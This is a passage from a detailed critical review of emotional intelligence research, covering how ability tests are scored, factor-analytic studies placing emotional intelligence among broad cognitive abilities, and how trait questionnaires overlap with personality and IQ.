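For the second edition of the test, published in 2025, the developers replaced both the general consensus and the 21 separate experts with what they call veridical scoring, which judges answers by what research has established as true. Eight psychologists with published research in the area received manuals of 12 to 22 pages that summarized the literature on each branch. They rated every answer option for 159 questions as worth two points, one point or nothing, and then discussed their disagreements. The panel dropped six questions that had no clear answer.

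This method is an improvement because answers no longer score higher for being popular, and the experts had to consider evidence and hear one another's objections. But it works by removing disputed questions, so the test covers only what researchers already agree on. The developers also changed part of the key for statistical reasons. The video questions were too easy, so the developers stopped giving credit for answers that the panel had considered partly right. This made the questions harder, but the change was not based on any new evidence about the people in the videos.

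After a pilot study with 523 people, the developers also removed most of the questions that were only weakly related to the general factor behind all the others. The final test has 83 scored questions. Removing weakly related questions is standard practice and usually gets rid of bad ones. But if most questions test ordinary knowledge of emotions, a question that only exceptionally perceptive people answer correctly may look like a bad one.

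The developers then tried the test on 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. They had predicted that a single factor would account for the answers, but that model fitted poorly. A model with four factors, matching the four branches, fitted best. Three of the factors correlated strongly with one another, at 0.77 to 0.91, and the highest correlation was between understanding and managing emotions. Perceiving emotions correlated only 0.52 to 0.57 with the others. The developers had expected parts of one ability to correlate at about 0.60 or higher, and they acknowledge that perceiving emotions might be a separate ability.

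The total score had a reliability of 0.88, but the "connecting emotions" branch, formerly "using emotions", reached only 0.56. The developers kept it because they think it reflects a real ability, but they advise caution when interpreting its scores. High scores are still less precise than low ones. The 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way for someone who scores 130, where 100 is average, and about 9 points for someone who scores 85. The developers suggest that lower precision at high scores may be typical of tests about people, so the old scoring method may not have been the only cause.

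The two editions correlated 0.69 in a study of 221 people, after corrections for unreliability and for the narrow range of scores in the sample. They therefore share a little less than half of their variation. The understanding branches correlated 0.93, but the "using" branches correlated only 0.29. Because the developers changed the questions, response formats and scoring together, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the new scoring key. The developers had expected a correlation between 0.60 and 0.90, but they also report that different broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, correlate about 0.60 on average. The two editions therefore correlate only slightly more than tests of different abilities would, which is weak evidence of convergent validity.

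The research also needs independent checks. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso receive royalties from the test, its publisher paid for the studies, and the other researchers worked for the publisher during much or all of the project. The researchers don't release the raw data, because it could reveal the questions, so outsiders can't easily rescore the same answers with a different key.

### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

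The problem also affects a much simpler test, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues revised in 2001. For each of 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes, the test-taker chooses which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Researchers have used the test in well over a thousand studies, often to compare autistic people with others.

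The photographs came from magazines, so the developers couldn't ask the people in them what they had felt. They chose the correct words themselves and tested them on groups of eight judges. They kept a word if at least five judges agreed with it and no more than two chose the same wrong word. The correct answer for each pair of eyes is therefore the developers' opinion, backed by a majority of a small group of judges. The choices include words such as "aghast" and "despondent", so a small vocabulary can lower the score, as it could on the George Washington test.

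In a 2024 paper, Wendy Higgins and colleagues reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the test. They looked for six kinds of evidence that the scores mean what researchers take them to mean, including reliability, factor structure, and convergent and discriminant validity. They found none of the six in 63% of the studies. The evidence that researchers did report often fell short of accepted standards, and Higgins and colleagues concluded that the validity of the scores is largely unsubstantiated.

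## Ability emotional intelligence in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Researchers can study how scores on a test of emotional intelligence relate to other mental abilities, whatever answer key the test uses. If emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, alongside fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, it is separate from general intelligence (g) in the weaker sense of the word.

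MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) made the best-known attempt to place emotional intelligence among the model's broad abilities, which form its second stratum, in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*. They analyzed the scores of 688 college and community college students on 21 tests. Fifteen tests measured five accepted broad abilities, with three tests for each: fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and retrieval from memory. The other six came from the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, two each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. They left out the "using emotions" branch, which earlier work had found redundant with the others.

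### Four ways to arrange the same scores

MacCann and colleagues compared four kinds of model. Each makes a different prediction about the correlations among the tests.

| Model | What it assumes | What it would mean for emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | g is the only thing the tests share | The emotional tests are IQ tests in disguise |
| Correlated factors | There are eight abilities, which may correlate in any pattern | The three emotional skills are distinct, but may not belong together |
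| Hierarchical | The emotional skills form one ability, which depends partly on g | It is a broad ability like fluid reasoning |
| Bifactor | Each test draws directly on g and also on a narrower factor | Emotional skill adds something alongside g, not beneath it |

Given the same loadings on g, the hierarchical model predicts stronger correlations among the emotional skills than the one-factor model does. Suppose that perceiving, understanding and managing emotions each load 0.85 on an emotional factor, which loads 0.80 on g. Each skill then has an indirect loading of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, on g. If the skills shared only g, they would correlate at 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.46. With the emotional factor, they correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and this extra correlation is the reason to include the factor.

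Researchers judge these models by fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits the data than one in which the tests are all unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity, and should be below about 0.08.

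### The result for the 688 students

The one-factor model did not fit adequately. Simonet and colleagues, who later studied the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, give the figures for the other three models:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Eight correlated factors | 0.976 | 0.064 |
| Hierarchical | 0.977 | 0.062 |
| Bifactor | 0.973 | 0.072 |

MacCann and colleagues regarded the first two models as adequate and preferred the hierarchical one. The differences in fit are tiny, but the hierarchical model is simpler. The correlated-factors model estimates all 28 correlations among the eight factors. The hierarchical model reproduces them about as well from nine loadings: three that tie the emotional skills to the emotional factor, and six that tie that factor and the five accepted abilities to g.

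Emotional intelligence loaded 0.80 on general intelligence (g), so the two share 64% of their variance. MacCann and colleagues concluded that emotional intelligence is a broad ability, like fluid reasoning and visual processing, and proposed adding it to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

A loading of 0.80 is not enough reason to reject the new ability, because the accepted broad abilities are also close to g. It does mean that most of what the new ability measures is general intelligence. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the correlations among broad intelligences*, combined 60 articles and found that broad abilities correlate with each other at 0.52 to 0.66 on average, depending on the estimation method. They suggested using this as a standard for judging proposed broad abilities.

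Their figures are correlations between pairs of abilities, so they can't be compared directly with a loading on g. If all broad abilities load equally on g and share nothing else, the correlation between any two is the square of that loading. The typical loading is therefore between √0.52 and √0.66, or about 0.72 to 0.81. Emotional intelligence's loading of 0.80 is near the top of this range.

This helps settle how high a correlation with IQ is too high, a question that had troubled research on social intelligence for decades. A candidate that loads 0.95 on g is probably redundant, and one that loads 0.20 is hard to call an intelligence. But an ordinary loading is necessary, not sufficient, because a set of quantitative puzzles about football might also load 0.80 on g without measuring a separate intelligence.

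Simonet and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which perceiving, understanding and managing emotions correlate 0.34 to 0.55 with one another, and another in which these skills correlate 0.20 to 0.43 with fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge. The first range is mostly higher than the second, as Campbell and Fiske required, although the two overlap. The figures also show that the emotional factor, which contains only what the three skills have in common, resembles general intelligence more than any one of the skills does.

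### A replication with other tests

The study used only one emotional intelligence test, so its emotional factor might reflect the test rather than an ability. The test's scoring key is based on consensus, so people who tend to give conventional answers would gain points on all six emotional tasks, and the tasks would correlate even if they measured no common ability. The tasks also share a publisher, a style of question and, in several cases, a rating scale.

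Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, repeated the analysis with tests that anyone can use free of charge. They recruited 830 people online, and used one short test for each ability:

- letter and number series for fluid reasoning
- verbal reasoning questions for acquired knowledge
- ten pictures from the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test for perceiving emotions
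- short forms of MacCann and Roberts's two situational tests for understanding and managing emotions

The emotional tests correlated 0.50 with one another on average, and 0.38 with the two cognitive tests. Spearman's correction for unreliability widens this gap, because the emotional tests were less reliable than the cognitive ones. The corrected correlations are roughly 0.7 to 0.9 among the emotional tests and 0.4 to 0.65 between emotional and cognitive tests. These two ranges are much more distinct than those Day and her colleagues found for social intelligence, where the correlations among social tests fell entirely within the range of correlations between social and cognitive tests.

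Evans and colleagues then compared the same kinds of model.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for everything | 0.813 | 0.028 |
| Five correlated factors | 0.939 | 0.016 |
| Five factors directly under g | 0.903 | 0.020 |
| Emotional factor between the three emotional skills and g | 0.939 | 0.016 |
| Bifactor | No solution | No solution |

The comparison between the third and fourth rows is the most informative. Both models include g and have the same number of estimated parameters, but only one groups the emotional skills together. Its CFI is 0.939, compared with 0.903 for the other, so the emotional tests shared something that g did not account for. Evans and colleagues did not use the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, so that test's peculiarities can't explain the result.

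Emotional intelligence loaded 0.70 on g in this study, and fluid reasoning loaded 0.74. In the first run, the program estimated a negative variance for the part of acquired knowledge that is independent of g, which is impossible (a Heywood case). Evans and colleagues used a standard fix and set that variance to zero, which made acquired knowledge and g the same factor. The g in this model is therefore whatever the 16 verbal reasoning questions measure, and 0.70 is only the correlation of emotional intelligence with verbal reasoning.

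The study used only two cognitive tests besides the emotional ones, so a better estimate of g was unlikely. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were few and brief, and that they covered intelligence narrowly. They kept the tests short to avoid tiring participants, since the questionnaire already took about an hour. The study is good evidence that emotional tests form their own cluster, but its evidence about how distinct that cluster is from general intelligence is weak.

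### The Geneva test and the skill that fell outside

Simonet and colleagues gave the Geneva Emotional Competence Test to 821 students at an American university. The test has separate sections on recognizing emotions, understanding them, regulating one's own and managing other people's. The students also had six minutes to solve nine problems from Raven's matrices, a test of fluid reasoning in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern.

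Scores for regulating one's own emotions did not follow the pattern expected of an ability. They correlated −0.03 with the matrices, 0.00 with recognizing emotions and −0.01 with understanding them. Their strongest correlation, −0.30, was with neuroticism, the personality trait of tending to feel anxious and upset. One likely reason is that the test asked people to choose what they would think or do in a situation, which measures typical rather than maximal performance. Simonet and colleagues suggest asking people for the best response instead, and testing whether the scores then correlate more strongly with cognitive ability. They also consider that managing one's own feelings may be separate from understanding other people, as Gardner proposed.

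The other three sections correlated 0.34 or 0.35 with one another and 0.26 to 0.33 with the matrices. Simonet and colleagues count this in the test's favor, because an intelligence should correlate with other intelligences. It is less encouraging by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because a test that asks people to recognize feelings in videos correlated hardly more with a test about emotional situations than with a test of abstract patterns.

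The structural models gave better evidence of an emotional ability. In one, Simonet and colleagues used fluid reasoning to represent general ability and examined what the emotional sections had in common after removing its effect. The sections still correlated with one another at 0.27 to 0.53, so they share something beyond fluid reasoning. That could be emotional skill, but it could also be verbal ability, because the students had to choose among 14 emotion words in the recognition section and read short stories in the others. They took no vocabulary test or other measure of acquired knowledge that could help separate the two explanations.

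The study also did not test the model that MacCann and colleagues preferred. Its hierarchical model placed each emotional section directly under g, with no emotional factor in between. This model had excellent fit (CFI 0.991), but a model with freely correlated factors fit significantly better, mainly because the sections on regulating one's own emotions and managing other people's correlated more than the hierarchy allowed. The results support a general factor behind most of the test, but they can't confirm that emotional intelligence is a single broad ability.

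### Too few tests for each emotional skill

MacCann and colleagues met Guilford's minimum of three tests per factor for the five cognitive abilities but had only two tests for each emotional skill. Two tests have one correlation between them, and many pairs of loadings can produce it. If the faces and pictures tests correlate 0.36, both may load 0.6 on perceiving emotions, or one may load 0.9 and the other 0.4. Researchers have to use the skill's correlations with the rest of the battery to determine the loadings.

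Two tests from the same battery may also correlate because they use the same format. The faces task and the pictures task both ask people to rate how strongly an image expresses certain emotions. Someone who tends to choose the middle of a rating scale will do so in both, and in the analysis this habit will look like skill in perceiving emotions.

The later studies did not solve this problem. Evans and colleagues used one test for each skill, and Simonet and colleagues used one test section for each and split it into parts. In both studies, the factor for a skill is therefore the test or section with random error removed. Evans and colleagues call for further replications with several tests of each ability. Until someone varies the tests as Campbell and Fiske recommended, it is hard to say how much each factor reflects the emotional skill and how much it reflects the test format.

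This objection is weaker against the emotional factor above the three skills, because that factor is based on correlations between tasks that look quite different, such as judging eyes in a photograph and choosing advice for a colleague.

### Emotional understanding and verbal knowledge

Understanding emotions is the emotional skill that is hardest to tell apart from something psychologists already measure. According to Simonet and colleagues, it accounts for much of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test's overlap with cognitive ability. This is because it depends on vocabulary. Someone who is asked which emotions combine to make contempt, for example, needs to know what "contempt" means. The two situational tests in the study by Evans and colleagues correlated 0.45 and 0.50 with verbal reasoning, but only 0.35 and 0.33 with letter and number series.

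Emotional understanding might therefore be a kind of acquired knowledge, like knowledge of history. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model already has a place for something similar. Carroll included a narrow ability called knowledge of behavioral content, which came from Guilford's tests of social understanding, and treated it as an aspect of knowledge.

A researcher could test this by checking whether a model that places emotional understanding under acquired knowledge fits as well as one that places it with the other emotional skills. None of the eight models that Evans and colleagues took from the 2014 study places it under acquired knowledge. In their replication, the corrected correlation between the two situational tests is about 0.87, well above their correlations with verbal reasoning. This is some relevant evidence, but both tests consist of short written stories with several possible answers,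 so the shared format may explain part of the difference.

Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, combined 2,322 correlations and similar results from 87 studies to compare abilities that concern people, such as emotional and social intelligence, with abilities that concern things, such as visuospatial and quantitative ability. They concluded that the two groups are clearly distinct. This makes it hard to argue that emotional intelligence is only g. It is less useful against the objection about verbal knowledge, because the ability closest to emotional understanding is vocabulary, not visuospatial ability.

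### What a bifactor model can absorb

Bifactor models fit data on intelligence very well. In a 2017 comparison that Simonet and colleagues cite, they fit better than hierarchical models in 90% of cases. Critics suspect that these models fit well because they are flexible.

In a hierarchical model, g affects a test only through the test's broad ability. If emotional intelligence loads 0.80 on g, the part of it independent of g has a loading of 0.60, since 0.80² + 0.60² = 1. A test that loads 0.70 on emotional intelligence then loads 0.56 on g and 0.42 on the independent part, and a test that loads 0.50 on emotional intelligence loads 0.40 and 0.30. The ratio is four to three for every such test. A bifactor model removes this restriction and estimates each test's two loadings separately. Because the hierarchical model is a special case of the bifactor model, the bifactor model will usually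 fit at least as well, even if its extra freedom only captures accidents such as two questions with similar wording.

For that reason, a good bifactor fit is weak evidence for a separate emotional ability. MacCann and colleagues don't rely on one, because in their data the bifactor model fit worst of the three on indices that account for its complexity. Evans and colleagues could not get a bifactor model to produce a solution, which they attribute to analyzing single questions instead of test scores. They add that no theory of intelligence takes the bifactor form. Simonet and colleagues disagree, and trace the form to Carroll's own thinking.

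Simonet and colleagues preferred a bifactor model because the evidence for g is so broad, although the indices that penalize complexity favored five correlated factors. The model also let them estimate how much of a person's score on one section reflects only that skill. The share was 18% for understanding emotions, 22% for recognizing them and 40% for managing other people's. It was 77% for regulating one's own emotions, but mainly because that skill was unrelated to the general factor.

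With figures this low, if a manager scores high on understanding emotions but low on recognizing them, those scores mostly reflect general ability and chance. Simonet and colleagues think such tests may be able to measure a person's overall emotional intelligence, but not their separate emotional abilities.

### "Hot" and "cool" abilities

Schneider, Mayer and Newman (2016) accept several of these objections in their reply, *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences*. They divide abilities by the kind of information involved. Cool intelligences deal with impersonal matters, such as the meaning of words or the rotation of shapes. Hot intelligences deal with personally significant matters, such as emotions, personality and social relations. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model grew out of research on cool intelligences, so emotional intelligence may be absent from it more because of what psychologists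 chose to test than because of how the mind is organized.

Two of the three were not neutral. Mayer helped to develop the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, and Newman was one of MacCann's co-authors. Still, they don't treat the 2014 result as final. They warn that taxonomies would fall into chaos if researchers amended them after every new study, and they set conditions that any new broad ability should meet:

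- It has a clearly described set of problems, which different research teams could turn into tests.
- Tests can measure it by performance, not by asking people about themselves.
- It develops with age and correlates positively with other abilities.
- Different kinds of test of it agree with one another more than with tests of other things.
- It predicts something that matters beyond what the established abilities predict.
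- It has a plausible basis in the brain and in human evolution.

The fifth condition comes from a warning by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, after whom the model is partly named, that a researcher can always produce a factor by putting enough similar tests into a battery. Cattell called such factors "bloated specifics". They can be recognized because they predict nothing outside the battery. Schneider, Mayer and Newman think emotional intelligence meets all six conditions reasonably well, including this one, although the evidence on grades and job performance has problems.

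They also point out that many of the objections apply equally to abilities already in the model. Few researchers have described fluid reasoning or visual processing in terms of specific mental operations, and the factors for these abilities merge or split depending on which tests a study includes. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds emotional intelligence to a stricter standard than visual processing, but it does not answer critics who think the standard was already too low.

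Even a factor that meets the statistical conditions might not correspond to a single ability. Schneider, Mayer and Newman imagine an analysis of physical skills in Norway that finds a factor combining accurate rifle shooting with endurance in cross-country skiing. The factor would be real, but it would exist because biathlon is popular. Similarly, families that talk a lot about feelings might raise children who are good at both naming expressions and calming people down, although the two skills have little to do with each other.

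Cattell's test for unity was whether the parts of a thing move together. If a dog and a cat are lying in a heap and someone calls the dog, its legs, ears and tail all move while the cat's stay where they are. To test emotional intelligence this way, Schneider, Mayer and Newman propose training people to recognize emotions and checking whether they also get better at understanding and managing them. In 2016 they knew of no evidence of such an effect, and they noted that most of the cool abilities lack this kind of evidence too.

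Evidence from brain injuries seems less favorable to treating emotional intelligence as a single ability. Schneider, Mayer and Newman cite lesion studies in which damage to different regions affected scores on different parts of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, and they count this as evidence that emotional intelligence has a basis in the brain. But by Cattell's rule, separate impairments are a reason to doubt that the parts belong to one ability.

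## Emotional intelligence questionnaires and their overlap with personality

Researchers also measure emotional intelligence with questionnaires in which people describe themselves. These questionnaires measure trait emotional intelligence, which is people's view of their own emotional tendencies and skills. The scores hardly correlate with IQ, so the main objection to the George Washington test does not apply to them. But they correlate strongly with scores on ordinary personality questionnaires.

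### What people rate

The clinical psychologist Reuven Bar-On published the first commercial emotional intelligence questionnaire, the Emotional Quotient Inventory, in 1997. People rate 133 short sentences on a five-point scale from "very seldom or not true of me" to "very often true of me or true of me". Bar-On began with about 1,000 sentences drawn from his clinical experience, earlier research and questions that other practitioners would ask in an interview, as he explains in *The Bar-On model of emotional-social intelligence (ESI)* (2006). He set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 to resemble IQ scores, and he had coined the term "EQ" as a doctoral student for the same reason.

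Unlike an IQ test, Bar-On's questionnaire also measures personality. Its 15 subscales include empathy and emotional self-awareness, but also assertiveness, independence, optimism and happiness, so being cheerful raises a person's EQ. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso call theories like this "mixed models" because they combine abilities with personality and motivation. Kang and colleagues quote Bar-On's 1997 definition of emotional intelligence as a set of "noncognitive" capabilities.

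Konstantinos Petrides, a psychologist at University College London, began work on the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire in 1998 for his doctorate. According to *Theory and Applications of Trait Emotional Intelligence* (Petrides and Mavroveli, 2018), he compared earlier models of emotional intelligence and related concepts, and kept the elements that appeared in more than one. The full version has 153 statements on 15 facets, which form four factors: well-being, self-control, emotionality and sociability. The facets include recognizing emotions and managing other people's feelings, but also self-esteem, optimism and self-motivation. The children's version includes the statements "I can control my anger" and "I'm a very happy kid".

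Many researchers prefer shorter scales, such as Wong and Law's from 2002. A typical statement is "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others." Antonakis objects that this is too easy to agree with, whereas the best answer on an ability test is less obvious. People may also be honestly wrong about themselves, since someone who often misses other people's feelings will miss much of the evidence that they do. Bar-On's inventory adjusts the scores of people who present themselves in an unusually good or bad light, but this can't correct honest mistakes.

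*The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) cites an estimate of up to 40 competing measures of emotional intelligence.

### Why the scores hardly correlate with IQ

Austin and Saklofske (2005) report in *Far Too Many Intelligences?* that emotional intelligence questionnaires have small or zero correlations with IQ tests. This does not necessarily show that the questionnaires measure an ability separate from general intelligence, because they differ from IQ tests in method as well as in subject. The early studies that compared social questionnaires with academic tests had the same problem.

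Self-ratings correlate weakly with test scores even when both concern the same ability. Two studies from the late 1990s found that people's estimates of their own IQ correlate only about 0.30 with their measured IQ. If a low correlation with measured IQ were proof of a new ability, "self-estimated intelligence" would count as one too.

Suppose that real emotional ability correlates 0.5 with IQ, and that people judge their emotional ability about as well as they judge their IQ, so that their ratings correlate 0.3 with their real ability. If nothing else connects the ratings with IQ, they will correlate with it at 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. Even if emotional ability were identical to IQ, the correlation would be only 0.30. A near-zero correlation between a questionnaire and an IQ test is therefore weak evidence that emotional ability is separate from g.

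### One name for two things

If questionnaires and ability tests both measure emotional intelligence, people who score high on one should usually score high on the other. The 2026 article cites a meta-analysis by Joseph and Newman that found a correlation of 0.26 between them after correction for unreliability, so the two share about 7% of their variation. Ability tests correlated about as weakly with the questionnaires as with cognitive intelligence, where the same meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.25.

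Using the name "emotional intelligence" for both questionnaire scores and performance test scores is a clear example of the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Austin and Saklofske point out that the shared name "rather pre-empts the issue" of whether the scores measure the same construct. Weis and Süß found the same problem with social intelligence, where self-ratings did not agree with test performance.

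Questionnaires and ability tests measure different things under the name "emotional intelligence", which makes their findings look contradictory. Emotional intelligence has almost no correlation with IQ when measured by questionnaire, but it loaded 0.80 on g when MacCann and colleagues used ability tests. In the early 2000s, Petrides and Adrian Furnham proposed the labels "trait" and "ability" emotional intelligence to distinguish them.

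The correlation of 0.26 is about as high as the one between estimated and measured IQ, so people may be describing the right ability inaccurately. But self-estimates are no substitute for an IQ test.

### Overlap with the five personality dimensions

Most personality researchers describe people on five broad dimensions, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) is the largest comparison of these dimensions with emotional intelligence. It is a meta-analysis of 142 data sets covering 36,268 people. Each cell below gives the observed correlation, with the correlation corrected for unreliability in brackets.

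| Dimension | All questionnaires | Petrides's questionnaire | Wong and Law's scale | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.27 (0.34) | 0.31 (0.38) | 0.15 (0.19) | 0.14 (0.18) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 (0.41) | 0.40 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.36) | 0.09 (0.11) |
| Extraversion | 0.34 (0.41) | 0.47 (0.56) | 0.07 (0.08) | 0.05 (0.06) |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 (0.36) | 0.37 (0.45) | 0.19 (0.24) | 0.16 (0.20) |
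| Neuroticism | −0.40 (−0.48) | −0.58 (−0.68) | −0.32 (−0.38) | −0.09 (−0.11) |

People who describe themselves as emotionally intelligent also describe themselves as calm, outgoing, reliable, friendly and curious. The overlap is largest for Petrides's questionnaire, which is the broadest, and smaller for Wong and Law's scale, which mainly covers understanding and regulating emotions. The very low correlation between that scale and extraversion comes largely from one study of 1,458 people. Without that study, the observed correlation is 0.17.

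The five dimensions also correlate with one another, so their overlaps with emotional intelligence can't be added up. Extending the formula for R² to five predictors and using the corrected correlations shows that together they account for about 36% of the variation in the questionnaires in general, about 63% in Petrides's, and only about 6% in the ability tests.

This overlap may be a case of the jangle fallacy, in which old traits are given a new name. Van der Linden and colleagues note that two personality questionnaires measuring the same dimension, such as extraversion, typically correlate between 0.40 and 0.80. The correlation between Petrides's questionnaire and neuroticism is −0.58, well within that range apart from the sign, so this figure alone can't distinguish his questionnaire from a reverse-scored measure of neuroticism. Its correlations with the other four dimensions show that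 it is more like a blend of all five.

The ability tests look much more distinct from personality, but van der Linden and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of discriminant validity, since a flawed test may correlate weakly with everything. The warning is fair and applies equally to the questionnaires' low correlations with IQ. Petrides co-wrote the paper and receives royalties from commercial use of his questionnaire, so he is not a neutral judge of the rival tests.

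### The general factor of personality

People who score toward the socially desirable end of one Big Five dimension tend to do so on the others. Some psychologists infer a general factor of personality from this pattern, much as Spearman inferred g. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret this factor as social effectiveness, a tendency to behave in ways that other people value. They estimated its correlation with each kind of emotional intelligence measure twice, once from the observed correlations and once from the corrected ones.

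| Measure | From observed correlations | From corrected correlations |
|---|---|---|
| All questionnaires | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Wong and Law's scale | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Ability tests | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The correction makes little difference because these are correlations between factors, which already leave out much of the random error in the scores. For Petrides's questionnaire, the model produced an impossible correlation above 1. It gave a usable solution only when the researchers treated trait emotional intelligence and the general factor of personality as identical. They concluded that the two are very similar and "perhaps even synonymous".

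The overlap is real, but the model may overestimate it. The model groups the five dimensions into two broader factors, stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and plasticity (openness and extraversion). The general factor is what those two have in common. As with the pairs of emotional tests in MacCann and colleagues' study, two factors are too few to determine the loadings, so the model uses emotional intelligence as a third variable. Emotional intelligence therefore has a loading of 0.86 on a factor that it helped to define.

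A questionnaire can get a very high loading this way by including both kinds of content. In the model for all questionnaires, stability and plasticity load 0.75 and 0.82 on the general factor, so they correlate about 0.62. A score that averaged the two would correlate about 0.90 with each, and the model would estimate its loading as √(0.90 × 0.90 / 0.62), or about 1.15. Petrides's questionnaire has statements about staying calm and others about being assertive and sociable, so its impossible result would be expected if the questionnaire partly measures a mixture of stability and plasticity. A simpler factor analysis gave loadings of 0.69 (observed) and 0.71 (corrected) for the questionnaires in general, and 0.90 and 0.91 for Petrides's.

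The overlap may also be inflated because the same people filled in both questionnaires. Someone with a flattering view of themselves will claim to be both calm and good with emotions, a halo effect in self-ratings. Some psychologists think the general factor of personality is mostly an artifact of this kind, and they have shown that it shrinks when researchers reword the statements to sound neither good nor bad.

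Van der Linden and colleagues reply that neutral wording may also remove the content being measured, because social effectiveness is itself desirable. They also cite studies in which the general factor predicted how many new customers salespeople attracted and how often people were arrested. Flattering answers can't easily explain these results, so they are good evidence that the factor is more than self-flattery. But their data included no measure of the tendency to give flattering answers, and they knew of no study that compared self-ratings with other people's ratings for personality and emotional intelligence together. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.86 comes from self-flattery.

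Other people's ratings give Petrides some support. Petrides, Niven and Mouskounti found moderate to high agreement between self-ratings and others' ratings in a small study of 34 ballet students and five teachers (*The trait emotional intelligence of ballet dancers and musicians*). That suggests the answers reflect something visible to others, though what they see could be ordinary personality.

### Petrides's case for keeping the construct

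Petrides largely accepts the criticism that trait emotional intelligence is part of personality. Petrides and Mavroveli say that it "concerns people's beliefs about their emotions", and that the other questionnaires measure the same thing whatever their developers claim. They think the mistake was relabeling personality traits as abilities. Their position is more consistent than Bar-On's because it predicts the near-zero correlation with IQ. However, keeping "intelligence" in the usual name invites the confusion that Petrides complains about. Their alternative name, "trait emotional self-efficacy", would avoid this jingle problem.

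If trait emotional intelligence belongs to personality, psychologists need a reason to use it in addition to the Big Five. Petrides and Mavroveli argue that it is distinct because its facets form a separate factor when researchers analyze them with the Big Five. They call this strong evidence of discriminant validity, but Cattell's warning about "bloated specifics" applies. Fifteen facets that one person wrote for one questionnaire are likely to form their own factor, whether or not they share anything important. The 37% of variation that the Big Five don't explain might reflect beliefs about emotions, but it might also reflect narrower personality traits or the way people respond to this questionnaire.

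They also place trait emotional intelligence at the lower levels of the personality hierarchy, because its factor correlates with the broad dimensions above it. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that it is the same as the general factor at the top, since a trait can't be both one of the narrow parts of personality and what all the broad parts have in common. Van der Linden and colleagues estimate that the part that doesn't overlap is 10 to 20%, and say that it includes some emotional content that existing models of personality leave out. If this content is what makes the construct distinctive, a much shorter questionnaire could measure it.

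Petrides's better argument is that a combined score can be useful without measuring anything new. Body mass index, for example, combines only height and weight, and doctors still use it. One score for confidence in handling emotions may be easier to interpret than five personality scores. Petrides and Mavroveli describe a study of adolescents in which those who had deliberately harmed themselves averaged 4.13 on trait emotional intelligence, compared with 4.62 for their peers. The overall correlation with self-harm was −0.31. Such a result could help identify young people at risk, but the correlation alone doesn't show that emotional confidence matters more than neuroticism.

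Petrides and Mavroveli cite many studies in which the questionnaires predicted outcomes beyond the Big Five. However, the outcomes they list for trait emotional intelligence include happiness, coping and emotion regulation, and the questionnaire itself has facets for happiness, stress management and emotion regulation. A questionnaire that asks people how happy they are can be expected to predict their happiness. Westfall and Yarkoni's warning also applies, because a 153-statement questionnaire may simply measure the Big Five more reliably than a short personality scale does.

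Van der Linden and colleagues consider it largely unnecessary to test whether trait emotional intelligence predicts outcomes beyond the Big Five. They argue that controlling for the Big Five removes most of what trait emotional intelligence consists of, just as controlling for verbal and numerical ability would remove most of g. The analogy is reasonable, but psychologists don't present g as another ability alongside verbal and numerical ability. If trait emotional intelligence relates to personality in the same way, it summarizes the established dimensions and doesn't add a new one. Van der Linden and colleagues still cite gains in predicting job performance as evidence for trait emotional intelligence, so they rely on the comparison they consider largely unnecessary.

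A fairer comparison would set Petrides's questionnaire against a personality questionnaire of similar length and detail, model the measurement error in both, and use outcomes that don't repeat the questionnaires' statements. If his questionnaire still predicted more, that would be evidence for the 10 to 20% that he and his colleagues believe is distinctive.

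## The claim that emotional intelligence matters more than IQ

Emotional intelligence became famous because of what people said it could predict. In 1995 Daniel Goleman, a psychologist who wrote about science for The New York Times, published the bestseller *Emotional Intelligence*, subtitled *Why It Can Matter More Than IQ*. Researchers have since tested the claim by measuring how much emotional intelligence tests add to predictions based on IQ and personality (their incremental validity). Ability tests add very little when predicting job performance and slightly more when predicting school grades. Questionnaires seem to add much more at work, but mostly because they overlap with measures psychologists already had.

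### From 20 percent to 80 percent

Goleman estimated that IQ accounts for at most about 20% of what determines success in life, leaving 80% to other factors. He admitted that nobody could say how much of the rest emotional intelligence explains, but he thought it could be as powerful as IQ and sometimes more so. Many readers and consultants ignored this and credited emotional intelligence with most of the 80%.

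If IQ correlates about 0.45 with some measure of success, it accounts for 0.45², or 20%, of the variation between people. The other 80% is everything that IQ doesn't predict, including personality, health, parents' money, luck and errors in measuring success, so it is a mistake to credit all of it to emotional intelligence. To account for the full 80%, emotional intelligence would have to be unrelated to IQ and correlate 0.89 with success.

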